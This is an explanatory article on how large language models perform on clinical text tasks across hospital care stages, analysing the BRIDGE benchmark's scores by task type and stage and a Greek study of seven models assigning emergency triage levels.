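# How well large language models perform at each stage of hospital care, and why classification scores higher than extraction and summarisation

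## Stages of care, text tasks and scoring

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets it follow written instructions, answer questions and draft documents. Hospitals are an obvious place to use one because so much of their work relies on text. Nurses, doctors, radiologists and clerks all write about the same patient and depend on what the others wrote. Hospitals and researchers have tried language models on most of this work, including sorting arriving patients by urgency, suggesting diagnoses, predicting who will die or be readmitted, extracting facts from notes, assigning billing codes and writing discharge summaries.

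Models tend to score high when they pick from a short list of permitted answers, and much lower when they have to find facts in free text or write a summary. Part of this gap may arise because extraction and summarisation are harder, and part because of how researchers score them. The scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each task involves and how it is scored.

### One patient from arrival to discharge

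Mrs Adler, an invented patient aged 71, walks into an emergency department short of breath. A triage nurse asks what is wrong, measures her temperature (38.6°C) and blood oxygen (91%), and writes a short note with her main complaint, some history and the vital signs. The nurse must then decide how urgently she needs a doctor. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 46 papers on language processing for emergency departments, describes triage as following a protocol rather than making a diagnosis. The nurse applies set rules to pick one of five levels, with Level 1 the most urgent, and assigns Mrs Adler Level 2. The rules differ between countries. The American Emergency Severity Index is based on the resources a patient will probably need, and the Australasian Triage Scale on the longest acceptable wait for a doctor.

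A doctor examines her, orders blood tests and a chest X-ray, and writes a note in the usual four parts: what the patient reports, what the doctor observes, the assessment and the plan. The laboratory and the radiologist add their reports. The diagnosis is pneumonia. Emergency staff then decide whether to send her home, admit her to a ward or admit her to intensive care, a decision they call disposition. She goes to a ward, with an admission note. The ward team might also want to predict how long she will stay, or whether she is likely to get worse. Predicting a later outcome from a patient's current record is a prognosis task.

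On the ward the texts are progress notes and drug charts, and the decisions are about treatment. She starts on amoxicillin, comes out in a rash and switches to another antibiotic. That evening the ward doctor writes two sentences:

> Breathlessness worsening for three days, fever since last night, no chest pain. Developed a rash after the first dose of amoxicillin, so changed to doxycycline.

Four days later the doctor decides that Mrs Adler can go home and who will check on her, then writes a discharge summary for her general practitioner and a page of plain instructions for her. A clerk then reads the record and assigns standard diagnosis codes, which the hospital needs for billing.

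Real hospital stays produce far more documents. In *From admission to discharge*, Klug, Beckh and colleagues (2024) worked with doctors to chart a lung cancer patient's hospital journey and divided it into seven stages: readings from home devices, admission, diagnosis, treatment, discharge, after-care and billing. Diagnosis typically generates the most documents. Clinicians at later stages work from earlier documents, so a mistake or omission can carry over from one stage to the next. If Mrs Adler's discharge summary omits the rash, her general practitioner may well prescribe amoxicillin again.

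### Two meanings of "stage"

Studies use "stage" to mean either the point in care at which a task arises or how much is known about the patient at that moment. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses the first meaning. It divides the treatment of nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, into six consecutive stages from the first work-up to follow-up, and sets criteria for each patient. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) uses the second meaning in a triage benchmark that controls which facts from a real emergency record are available as a conversation with the patient goes on, and traces each fact as it enters the dialogue.

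A patient's point in care and the state of knowledge about her usually advance together, since staff write more as care proceeds. But in *CP-Env* (2025), a simulated hospital where language models play the doctors, inconclusive evidence at the final stage can send the patient back to an earlier stage, with more information on record than when she was first there.

A more awkward mismatch arises when researchers build a test out of old records. Suppose they hand a model Mrs Adler's discharge summary and ask what triage level she should have had on arrival. The task belongs to triage, but the text already contains the X-ray, the diagnosis and the outcome. Srirag and colleagues warn that triage evaluations typically have this flaw to some degree, because they rely on notes or records with information from later in the visit, and that it inflates apparent accuracy. Their survey has a compact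 notation that helps here. Write *x* for the information available at that phase of care, *y* for the required output and *Y* for the set of permitted outputs. The model's answer is then the *y* in *Y* with the highest probability given *x*:

ŷ = argmax<sub>y ∈ Y</sub> p(y | x)

Two triage studies can share *Y*, the five levels, and have almost nothing in common in *x*.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 87 tasks from real clinical text in nine languages, sorts its tasks by source document and purpose into six stages: triage and referral, initial assessment, diagnosis and prognosis, treatment and intervention, discharge and administration, and research. Some of the results are odd. A task about timing in discharge summaries falls under initial assessment, and research is not a stage of a patient's care. A stage score is a useful average over tasks with a related purpose,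 but it does not measure how well a model could perform with the information available at that point in care.

It is clearer to use "clinical stage" only for the point in care when a task arises, and to consider separately what information was available.

### Task types

The task type describes the form of the work, regardless of the clinical stage. Wu and colleagues distinguish eight types, and Mrs Adler's two-sentence note can illustrate all of them.

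| Task type | What the model has to do | On Mrs Adler's note |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Choose a label from a fixed list | Does the note describe a bad reaction to a drug? Yes |
| Natural language inference | Decide whether a second statement follows from the text, contradicts it or does neither | "She has chest pain": contradiction. "She smokes": neither |
| Semantic similarity | Rate how close two texts are in meaning | The first sentence and "three days of increasing shortness of breath, feverish overnight, no chest pain": near the top of the scale |
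| Named entity recognition | Find the medical terms and label their kind | Breathlessness, fever, chest pain, rash: symptoms. Amoxicillin, doxycycline: drugs |
| Event extraction | Find the medical terms together with their attributes or relations | Breathlessness: present, three days. Chest pain: absent. Rash: present, caused by amoxicillin |
| Normalisation and coding | Map the note, or terms in it, to a standard code system | In the American version of the ICD-10 disease list, fever: R50.9; shortness of breath: R06.02 |
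| Question answering | Write an answer to a health question | Why did my antibiotic change? Because you came out in a rash after the first dose of amoxicillin |
| Summarisation | Condense the text and keep what the next reader needs | Rash after amoxicillin, changed to doxycycline |

Classification, inference and similarity tasks each have a short label set, or list of permitted answers. Choosing one answer from such a list is structured classification. The set of possible answers, *Y*, has two members for the question about the drug reaction, but for a summary it includes every text anyone could write. Coding is hard to categorise because its list is fixed but has many thousands of entries.

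Entity recognition and event extraction are both forms of information extraction, which means finding stated facts in free text and returning them in a fixed format. The difference between them matters in medicine because a correct list of entities includes "chest pain", which appears in the note, even though Mrs Adler does not have it. Only the attribute "absent" makes that clear. Researchers call it phenotyping when the aim is to determine which conditions or traits a patient has.

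The same type of task can appear at several clinical stages. Setting a triage level and predicting whether a patient will die in hospital are both classification. A single stage can also include several types, as in Wu and colleagues' triage and referral tasks, which cover classification, inference and question answering. Any comparison between stages is therefore partly a comparison between different mixtures of task types.

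### From a note to a test item

Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, which introduces the MedHELM benchmark, breaks a test item into four parts: the context (the text to analyse), the prompt (the instruction), a reference response and a metric for comparing the model's output with that response. For Mrs Adler's triage, the context is the nurse's note, the prompt is a request for a level from 1 to 5, the reference response is 2 and the metric is whether the model's number matches the reference.

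Researchers commonly write the prompt in one of three styles. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions. A few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples (BRIDGE uses five). A chain-of-thought prompt includes an instruction to write out the reasoning step by step before the answer.

The reference responses together make up the reference standard, and their quality depends on where they came from. Wu and colleagues kept the labels from their source datasets, some from expert annotators and some from structured fields in hospital records. If the nurse had put Mrs Adler at Level 3 and the researchers had used that as the reference, an answer of Level 2 would count as wrong even if it were sensible.

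### Accuracy, F1 and ROUGE

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the chosen label matches the reference standard. If a model gets the triage level right for 7 of 10 patients, its accuracy is 0.70, which many papers report as 70. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so putting a Level 2 patient at Level 3 lowers the score as much as putting her at Level 5. Srirag and colleagues recommend measures that take the order of the levels into account.

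A useless model can also have high accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other. If 5 of 100 patients die and a model predicts survival for all of them, its accuracy is 0.95 even though it identifies none of the deaths.

Precision and recall make this visible. Precision is how much of what the model returned is right, and recall is how much of what was there it found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

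F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mrs Adler's note contains six entities. Suppose a model returns breathlessness, fever, rash and amoxicillin, but also wrongly returns "first dose" as the name of a drug. Four of its five answers are right, so precision is 4/5 = 0.80. The model found four of the six entities, so recall is 4/6 = 0.67. F1 is 0.73.

That figure covers only the entities. If attributes are scored too, and the model dates the fever to three days ago and gives doxycycline as the cause of the rash, only breathlessness and amoxicillin are right in every detail. Precision then falls to 2/5, recall to 2/6 and F1 to 0.36. Wu and colleagues call the lenient score subject-level F1 and the strict score event-level F1, and use the strict one as their main score for extraction.

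Researchers can average F1 across several labels in different ways. For the 100 patients above, F1 is 0.97 for survival and, by convention, 0 for death. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.49. Micro F1 pools all the cases before calculating the score, which gives 0.95, so the more common label dominates it.

Neither accuracy nor F1 suits a summary, because there are many good ways to write one. ROUGE is a family of scores for the words and word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text. BRIDGE uses the average of three: shared single words (ROUGE-1), shared pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) and the longest run of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed (ROUGE-L). Take "Rash after amoxicillin, changed to doxycycline" as the reference. It has six words and five pairs. Here are two possible outputs, also of six words each:

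| Model's summary | Single words | Word pairs | Longest common sequence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rash after doxycycline, changed to amoxicillin | 6/6 | 2/5 | 4/6 | 0.69 |
| Amoxicillin caused rash; doxycycline given instead | 3/6 | 0/5 | 2/6 | 0.28 |

The summary with the two drugs swapped scores higher, although the swap could hurt her. I made this example deliberately extreme, but Stanford HAI describes the same weakness in a case where adding or omitting the single word "fever" barely changes the overlap but may change the patient's care. BERTScore, which instead compares numerical representations of meaning, handles paraphrase better, though jargon and inconsistent formatting can lower its score.

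BRIDGE's main metric depends on the type of task. It is accuracy for classification, inference, similarity and the coding of whole documents; event-level F1 for extraction and the coding of individual terms; and the ROUGE average for question answering and summarisation. Because the metrics differ, a score of 0.5 on one group of tasks is not equivalent to 0.5 on another.

### Exam questions

Older tests of medical models used licensing-exam questions, especially multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The question writer has already selected the relevant facts and written them in clean prose, and the right answer is among the options. Real notes are messier. Wu and colleagues mention abbreviations, acronyms and non-standard expressions, and a hurried doctor could easily have written Mrs Adler's first sentence as "SOB 3/7, febrile o/n, nil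 CP".

Stanford HAI compares judging clinical readiness by exam results to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules. In an interview for Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the computer scientist Deborah Raji says that a test of knowledge recall is very different from a test of summarising doctors' notes, and that multiple-choice results are a poor guide to how real doctors perform too. The missing property is called construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that the builders of medical benchmarks should put it first.

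A high exam score is decent evidence that a model can recall useful medical facts, such as that amoxicillin is a penicillin, but much weaker evidence that it would find one line about a rash in a long record and include it in the discharge summary.

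## The BRIDGE benchmark's scores by stage and task

BRIDGE tests the same models on tasks from every clinical stage, using the same style of prompt. Wu and colleagues built it partly in response to exam-style tests, and partly because earlier studies of real hospital text tended to cover one specialty, one language or a few models. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in June 2026, according to *Evaluating AI Performance for Everyday Patient Care*, an announcement from Mass General Brigham, the American hospital group that ran much of the testing.

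Models scored far higher on diagnosis and prognosis than at any other stage. Much of that lead comes from the kinds of task BRIDGE includes at each stage, and would exist even if models were equally useful at every stage.

### Datasets, models and prompts

Wu and colleagues looked for datasets of real clinical text that other researchers can obtain and that contain at least 200 samples. They found 59 and turned them into 87 tasks, 13 of them new. The text comes from hospital records and published case reports in 68 tasks, and from online conversations between patients and doctors in the other 19. Of the 87 tasks, 35 are in English, 16 in Chinese, 14 in Spanish, and the other 22 in Japanese, German, Russian, French, Norwegian and Portuguese.

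Each prompt describes the input, explains the task using the original dataset's label definitions, and sets an output format that a script can read. The three prompting styles use the same wording except for the solved examples and the instruction on whether to explain the answer.

The team ran 95 models on 138,472 test items in all three styles, producing about 39.5 million answers. The models include closed commercial systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini series, and open models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The open models range from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and some had extra training on medical text.

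A model's overall score is the plain average of its main metric over the 87 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. A task with 153 test items therefore counts as much as one with 11,199. The best zero-shot score was 44.8, from Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model trained to reason at length before answering, both scored 44.2. The 95% confidence intervals of these three scores overlap, so their ranking is not reliable.

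### Scores by task type

The differences between task types are much larger. These are the zero-shot scores of the three leading models:

| Task type | Number of tasks | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Text classification | 23 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 68.3 |
| Semantic similarity | 3 | 47.9 | 35.9 | 30.2 |
| Named entity recognition | 19 | 45.3 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
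| Summarisation | 5 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Event extraction | 20 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 31.8 |
| Question answering | 5 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Normalisation and coding | 8 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 9.3 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the high scores for inference and classification to their clear, discrete label sets, which leave less room for ambiguity in the output. This explanation seems right but incomplete. Similarity tasks also have a short list of possible answers, but they score between 30 and 48, perhaps partly because accuracy gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

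The inference score also rests on only four tasks, one of which is a Russian translation of another. These two tasks differ only in language, and every model did better on the English version.

No model scored highest on every task. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had the highest classification score of all 95 models, 70.9, but scored 28.4 on entity recognition and 8.0 on question answering. Its classification score would therefore be a poor guide for a hospital choosing a model to extract drug names from notes.

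Medical training did not reliably raise scores either. MeLLaMA-70B-chat, a medical model, scored 32.3 overall, while the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 39.1. Google's MedGemma-27B scored 40.8 and its general-purpose counterpart 39.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues think most medical models are limited by older base models and by being trained mainly on journal articles, with few patient records.

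Each task type covers a broad range of tasks. The team's public leaderboard, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), lists a score for each model on each task. GPT-4o's event extraction average of 29.1 includes a 64.0 for finding drug side effects in short passages from case reports and a 2.6 for extracting medication details from discharge summaries, which are about sixty times as long. A hospital can learn rather little from the label "event extraction" without knowing how long the documents are and how much detail the output must contain.

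### From tasks to stages

To sort the tasks into stages, Wu and colleagues first labelled each task with a clinical application, such as diagnosis, medication information or billing. They then assigned the 20 applications to the six stages, based on clinical expertise and the usual course of a patient's care.

The ten tasks in the triage and referral stage mostly use online consultations and patients' health questions, and none involves emergency triage. Six are in Chinese. In five tasks the model writes a reply, in three it gives a label such as the right hospital department, and the other two are inference tasks. A good score at this stage would therefore be weak evidence that a model could put Mrs Adler at Level 2.

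| Stage | Tasks by type | GPT-4o | Best of 95 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and prognosis | 11 classification | 77.4 | 81.0 (gpt-oss-120B) |
| Research | 6 entity, 4 classification, 3 similarity, 2 inference, 2 event | 54.8 | 56.5 (Gemini-2.5-Flash) |
| Triage and referral | 5 question answering, 3 classification, 2 inference | 46.2 | 47.5 (Gemini-2.0-Flash) |
| Initial assessment | 9 event, 3 entity, 3 summarisation | 36.0 | 37.1 (Gemini-1.5-Pro) |
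| Treatment and intervention | 8 entity, 8 event, 3 classification | 35.9 | 39.6 (Gemini-2.5-Flash) |
| Discharge and administration | 8 coding, 2 classification, 2 entity, 2 summarisation, 1 event | 25.3 | 25.3 (GPT-4o) |

(The main text of the article also credits gpt-oss-120B with a lead in discharge and administration. In the supplement it scores 19.0 there, and its lead is in diagnosis and prognosis.)

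Wu and colleagues say that the high scores for diagnosis and prognosis are "likely due to the prevalence of well-structured classification tasks", while other stages involve more extraction and text generation. They did not test this explanation, but readers can check it against their figures.

### How task mix changes a stage score

A stage score is an average over the tasks in that stage, so it can be written as a weighted sum:

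stage score = Σ<sub>t</sub> w<sub>t</sub> × s<sub>t</sub>

Here *w<sub>t</sub>* is the share of the stage's tasks that belong to type *t*, and *s<sub>t</sub>* is the model's average score on those tasks.

Take two invented stages and use GPT-4o's average for each task type. The first stage is 80% classification and 20% entity recognition, and the second is 20% classification, 50% event extraction and 30% summarisation:

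- First stage: 0.8 × 69.2 + 0.2 × 45.3 = 64.4
- Second stage: 0.2 × 69.2 + 0.5 × 29.1 + 0.3 × 33.5 = 38.4

The two stages' scores are 26 points apart, although the same model is equally good at each type of work in both.

The same calculation works for the real stages. Triage and referral has five question-answering tasks, three classification tasks and two inference tasks, so the predicted score is (5 × 16.8 + 3 × 69.2 + 2 × 87.4) / 10 = 46.6. GPT-4o's actual score was 46.2.

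| Stage | Predicted from task mix | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and prognosis | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| Research | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| Triage and referral | 46.6 | 46.2 |
| Initial assessment | 33.2 | 36.0 |
| Treatment and intervention | 42.3 | 35.9 |
| Discharge and administration | 26.3 | 25.3 |

Three of the six predictions are within a point of the actual score, and the only information the calculation uses about each stage is its mix of task types. The predictions look slightly more accurate than they should, because each task type's average includes the tasks being predicted. This matters most for the diagnosis and prognosis stage, which has 11 of the 23 classification tasks.

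Leaving those 11 out gives a fairer test. GPT-4o averages 61.6 on the other 12 classification tasks, 44.2 on the whole benchmark and 77.4 on diagnosis and prognosis. So about 17 points of that stage's 33-point lead over the benchmark average come from its tasks being classification, and about 16 from their being easier than the other classification tasks.

The phrase "well-structured" may cover some of that second part. GPT-4o scored 92.5 on a diagnosis task with only four abdominal conditions to choose from. Outside this stage, it scored 18.1 on choosing medication to fit an online consultation and 35.3 on sorting Japanese reports of medication incidents by type. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when one answer is very common, which is a concern for this stage's mortality tasks.

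Comparing only classification tasks also helps separate the effect of stage from that of task type. On these tasks, GPT-4o averages 77.4 for diagnosis and prognosis, 67.0 for discharge and administration, 67.0 for research, 66.9 for triage and referral, and 45.6 for treatment. Initial assessment has no classification tasks. The gap between diagnosis and discharge shrinks from 52 points to 10. But the discharge average covers only two tasks, with scores of 95.5 and 38.4, so even the 10-point gap is unreliable.

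A stage's average can also be far from the score on every task in it. GPT-4o averaged 46.2 for triage and referral, but it scored 60 or more on five of the tasks and 21 or less on the other five. Three of these tasks use the same collection of Chinese consultations. GPT-4o scored 67.5 for choosing a department, 60.1 for choosing a sub-department and 19.1 for writing the reply. The first two scores are relevant to a hospital that wants to route patients' messages, and the third to one that wants to answer them. The second hospital would also need to consider whether ROUGE is a sensible way to judge a reply.

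The stages also differ in the language and source of their tasks. Seven of the 11 diagnosis and prognosis tasks are in English, while nine of the 15 discharge and administration tasks are in Spanish. Four of the 15 initial assessment tasks come from one competition on risk factors for heart disease, so a model that does poorly on those notes loses points on all four tasks.

The stage scores are accurate averages of the tasks that researchers happened to have data for, but they can't support a claim such as "models are three times as good at diagnosis as at discharge work".

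### Solved examples help

Few-shot prompting with five randomly chosen examples raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models. Gemini-1.5-Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest in the study, and GPT-4o's rose from 44.2 to 52.6.

Examples in the prompt help weak models partly by showing them the required format. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, produced a readable answer 56.1% of the time without examples and 95.7% of the time with them. Its score rose from 14.2 to 33.1.

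Better formatting can't explain much of the improvement in strong models, because GPT-4o's answers were already in a valid format 99.2% of the time without examples. Wu and colleagues found that examples substantially improved entity recognition and event extraction, and suggest that they clarify the detailed definitions these tasks depend on. In Mrs Adler's note, for instance, a model could reasonably return "breathlessness" or "breathlessness worsening for three days" as the symptom. Either would be useful to a doctor, but only one will match the reference standard, and a solved example can show which.

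If that explanation is right, incomplete instructions account for some of the zero-shot gap between classification and extraction. A hospital that plans to extract the same facts from thousands of notes can easily write five examples first, so the few-shot scores are probably the better guide for that use. Even with five examples, coding stayed at around 15, and question answering and summarisation at around 20.

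### Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly does not

Chain-of-thought prompting improved only 11 of the 95 models, and the largest gain was 2.1 points. GPT-4o's score fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 44.8 to 43.3.

Formatting problems again explain part of the drop. The share of valid answers fell for 62 models when the prompt asked for an analysis first. In the worst case, the medical model BioMistral-7B, valid answers fell from 90.6% to 24.4% and the score roughly halved. But GPT-4o's valid share barely moved, from 99.2% to 98.7%, so something else must explain most of the 3.5 points it lost. Wu and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that models lack the medical knowledge for several steps of reasoning and that longer reasoning gives them more chances to invent things.

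Models trained specifically to reason did well on BRIDGE. The Chinese Qwen3 models allow a fairly clean comparison because users can switch their built-in reasoning on or off. With a plain zero-shot prompt, built-in reasoning raised the overall score at all eight model sizes tested this way. Qwen3-8B scored 33.9 with reasoning off and 40.0 with it on. It scored 33.3 when built-in reasoning was off and the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis.

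The improvement varied by task type. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gained 12.5 points on entity recognition, 8.4 on event extraction and 5.7 on classification, but lost 6.1 on similarity and 2.1 on question answering. A model with trained reasoning is therefore worth using for extraction or classification, but adding an instruction to think step by step is unlikely to produce the same gains.

### The gap between exam scores and BRIDGE scores

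DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on United States licensing-exam questions in tests by Tordjman and colleagues (2025), but 44.2 on BRIDGE. Wu and colleagues call the gap "sobering" and treat it as a sign of how limited current models are in clinical use.

The contrast fits the earlier warnings about exam scores, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because 92 is an accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while 44.2 is an average of accuracy, F1 and ROUGE scores. A fairer comparison uses only the BRIDGE tasks that also require choosing one answer from a list. DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.4 on classification and 87.6 on inference, about 24 and 4 points below its exam result. The remaining difference comes from including types of task that weren't in the exam, scored on scales where no one may be able to reach 100.

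Nobody knows what a good doctor would score on BRIDGE, and Wu and colleagues say future work should provide a validated human baseline. Without one, a score of 44.2 can't be read as 44% of the way to competence. A physician might score close to 100 on some of the inference tasks but do quite badly at matching another doctor's wording in a summary, or at predicting length of stay, where the record at that point may not contain enough information.

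### Contamination and other limits

A model may have been trained on the test texts in public datasets. To check for this, Wu and colleagues cut each test text off after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue it. If the model's next five tokens exactly matched the original at three or more of the five cuts, they flagged the item as possibly leaked.

BRIDGE reports results for the largest model in each family, and on most tasks the risk that the model had seen the test data in training was low. The check did find signs that Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical had seen a set of online consultations and that MeLLaMA-70B had seen a set of notes on drug side effects. In both cases, the model's developers had used those data in training.

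That is reassuring evidence that the method can detect memorised text. It is weaker evidence that the models had not trained on data from the other tasks, since a model could learn from a document without being able to recite its opening word for word. The check also covers only the input text, so it would miss a model that had learned the answers.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They did not ask clinicians to recheck the reference labels that came with the original datasets. Some tasks, such as the four on heart disease risk, share source documents. The team also used simple prompts and did not tune them, train the models further on the tasks or let the models look things up. A hospital that did any of these things might well get better results. They recommend using BRIDGE to narrow down candidate models before more rigorous testing for a specific use, which seems about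 right.

### Newer models

The paper covers models released up to September 2025. It leaves out several that were already available, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, because the team could run only the models available to it on systems that comply with American health privacy law.

Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital have since added more models to the leaderboard, bringing the total to 107 in the April 2026 update. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B leads the zero-shot ranking with 46.7, about 2 points above the best score in the paper, and is small enough for many hospitals to run themselves. But the leaderboard's summary lists no closed commercial model newer than Gemini-2.5-Flash, from May 2025, so BRIDGE provides little evidence of how well the strongest current systems would do.

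The pattern of scores across task types has changed much less than the ranking of models. Gemma-4-31B scores 89.6 on inference, 72.3 on classification, 51.2 on entity recognition, 34.1 on summarisation, 32.0 on event extraction, 13.9 on question answering and 7.3 on coding. By stage, it scores 82.7 for diagnosis and prognosis and 25.6 for discharge and administration. Llama-2-70B-chat, released in July 2023, is far weaker overall at 25.2, but it also does best on inference and classification and worst on coding.

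## Triage of 39,375 emergency patients by seven models

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on emergency triage, which BRIDGE's triage tasks do not include. For each of 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, the models read a short description of the patient and chose one of five levels of urgency.

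The best of the seven models agreed with the doctors on only about six patients in ten, and three agreed on fewer than four in ten. Agreement was this low even though triage has just five permitted answers, which, judging by BRIDGE, should make it one of the easier tasks.

### Four questions, five levels

The hospital uses the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. According to teaching slides from TTUHSC, a medical university in Texas, Level 1 patients need an immediate life-saving intervention and Level 2 patients are in a high-risk situation. The other levels are for stable patients who will probably need several resources (Level 3), one (Level 4) or none (Level 5). Resources include blood tests, X-rays and intravenous drugs.

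Staff reach the level through four questions:

1. Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now? If so, Level 1.
2. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused or in severe distress? If so, Level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need? None means Level 5, and one means Level 4.
4. If the answer is two or more, are the vital signs dangerous? If so, consider Level 2. Otherwise, Level 3.

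Mrs Adler needs blood tests and an X-ray, which points to Level 3. But the blood oxygen in her note is 91%, just below the scale's danger threshold of 92%, so the nurse moves her up to Level 2.

The scale also mixes two kinds of judgement. Levels 1 and 2 depend on how much danger the patient is in, while Levels 3 to 5 depend on a prediction of the care the hospital will provide.

### What the doctors and the models knew

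The visits took place between June 2024 and July 2025. Twenty-five emergency doctors, who receive annual ESI training, assigned the levels as patients arrived and consulted a senior colleague when unsure. Their decisions are the reference standard.

Nedos and colleagues turned each record into an anonymous vignette in English. It included the patient's age and symptoms, plus any vital signs and level of consciousness the doctor had recorded at triage, but no later test results or final diagnosis. The doctors still had an advantage over the models because they could see whether a patient was pale, sweating or struggling to speak.

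Every model received the same prompt through its public interface, on default settings. The prompt asked for the patient's ESI level, a choice among 15 hospital destinations, and a 1 or 0 for whether the patient needed admission. It told the models to apply the ESI algorithm but did not state the algorithm's four questions or include solved examples.

The team excluded answers in the wrong format or with invented clinic names. This removed 2.1% of cases for GPT-5 in Thinking mode but 9.6% for DeepSeek, so the models' scores cover slightly different sets of patients.

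### Weighted kappa

Nedos and colleagues mainly used quadratic weighted kappa, which, unlike accuracy, penalises large errors more than small ones and corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − (Σ w<sub>ij</sub> O<sub>ij</sub>) / (Σ w<sub>ij</sub> E<sub>ij</sub>), where w<sub>ij</sub> = (i − j)²

*O<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of patients whom the doctor put at level *i* and the model put at level *j*. *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the number expected there if the model had assigned its levels at random. It equals the doctor's total for level *i* times the model's total for level *j*, divided by the number of patients. Errors of one, two and four levels have weights of 1, 4 and 16. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

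Take ten invented patients, two at each level, and three models that each get six of them right:

| Model | Its four errors | Accuracy | Total cost | κ<sub>w</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One patient from each of Levels 2 to 5, placed one level too urgent | 0.60 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.90 |
| B | One patient from each of Levels 1 to 4, placed one level not urgent enough | 0.60 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.90 |
| C | A Level 1 and a Level 5 patient swapped, and a Level 2 and a Level 4 patient swapped | 0.60 | 2 × 16 + 2 × 4 = 40 | 0.00 |

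The penalty expected by chance is 40 for all three models, so kappa is 1 − 4/40 = 0.9 for models A and B and 1 − 40/40 = 0 for model C. All three have the same accuracy, although model C gives the lowest priority to a patient who needs resuscitation.

Kappa squares the difference, which removes its direction, so A and B get the same score even though only B makes sick patients wait longer than they should.

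### Agreement on urgency

| Model | Valid answers | Same level as the doctor | κ<sub>w</sub> | Mean difference in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 35,581 | 59.4% | 0.467 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 38,410 | 43.6% | 0.465 | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37,897 | 48.0% | 0.402 | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 36,372 | 36.7% | 0.304 | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 36,585 | 34.2% | 0.261 | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 38,536 | 39.5% | 0.258 | −0.26 |
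| GPT-5 Instant | 37,884 | 40.1% | 0.176 | −0.15 |

The paper's abstract instead reports 61.7% accuracy and a kappa of about 0.467 for both DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4. The detailed results support that kappa for DeepSeek but not for Claude, and they don't contain the 61.7% figure. This discrepancy hardly changes the conclusion, because no model came near the 0.80 that Nedos and colleagues set as the threshold for strong agreement. They call agreement between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate. If DeepSeek's excluded answers count as wrong, its accuracy drops to about 54%, which is still the highest.

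The results for Gemini and GPT-5 Instant show that the invented example is realistic. Their accuracy differs by less than four points, but Gemini's kappa is more than twice as high. DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same kappa, even though their accuracies are 16 points apart. Gemini made many more errors than DeepSeek, but they were probably smaller on average.

### Undertriage and overtriage

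Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the reference, which can delay treatment for someone who is deteriorating. Overtriage means giving a more urgent level, which in a crowded department uses up beds and staff that sicker patients need. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition* lists old people and children as groups at higher risk of undertriage.

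All seven models had a negative mean difference, which means they overtriaged on average, since Level 1 is the most urgent. Grok rated patients about three quarters of a level too urgent on average.

GPT-5 Instant had the mean error closest to zero but also the lowest kappa, so its errors must have gone in both directions and partly cancelled out. A hospital would therefore need separate overtriage and undertriage rates, and ideally the undertriage rate for Levels 1 and 2 alone.

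### Clinic referral and admission

The models did better at choosing where to send patients. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same destination as the doctor, out of 15 options, 67.1% of the time, with an unweighted kappa of 0.619. DeepSeek's rate was almost the same, at 66.8%. GPT-5 Instant was again last, with a kappa of 0.229.

Claude's F1 scores for individual destinations varied enormously. It scored 0.87 for ophthalmology, 0.85 for paediatrics and 0.81 for ear, nose and throat. It scored 0.24 for the fast track, which takes minor cases, and 0.19 for the shock room, which takes the most severe. (Orthopaedics scored 0.02, but the hospital has no orthopaedics department and handles only a few urgent cases.)

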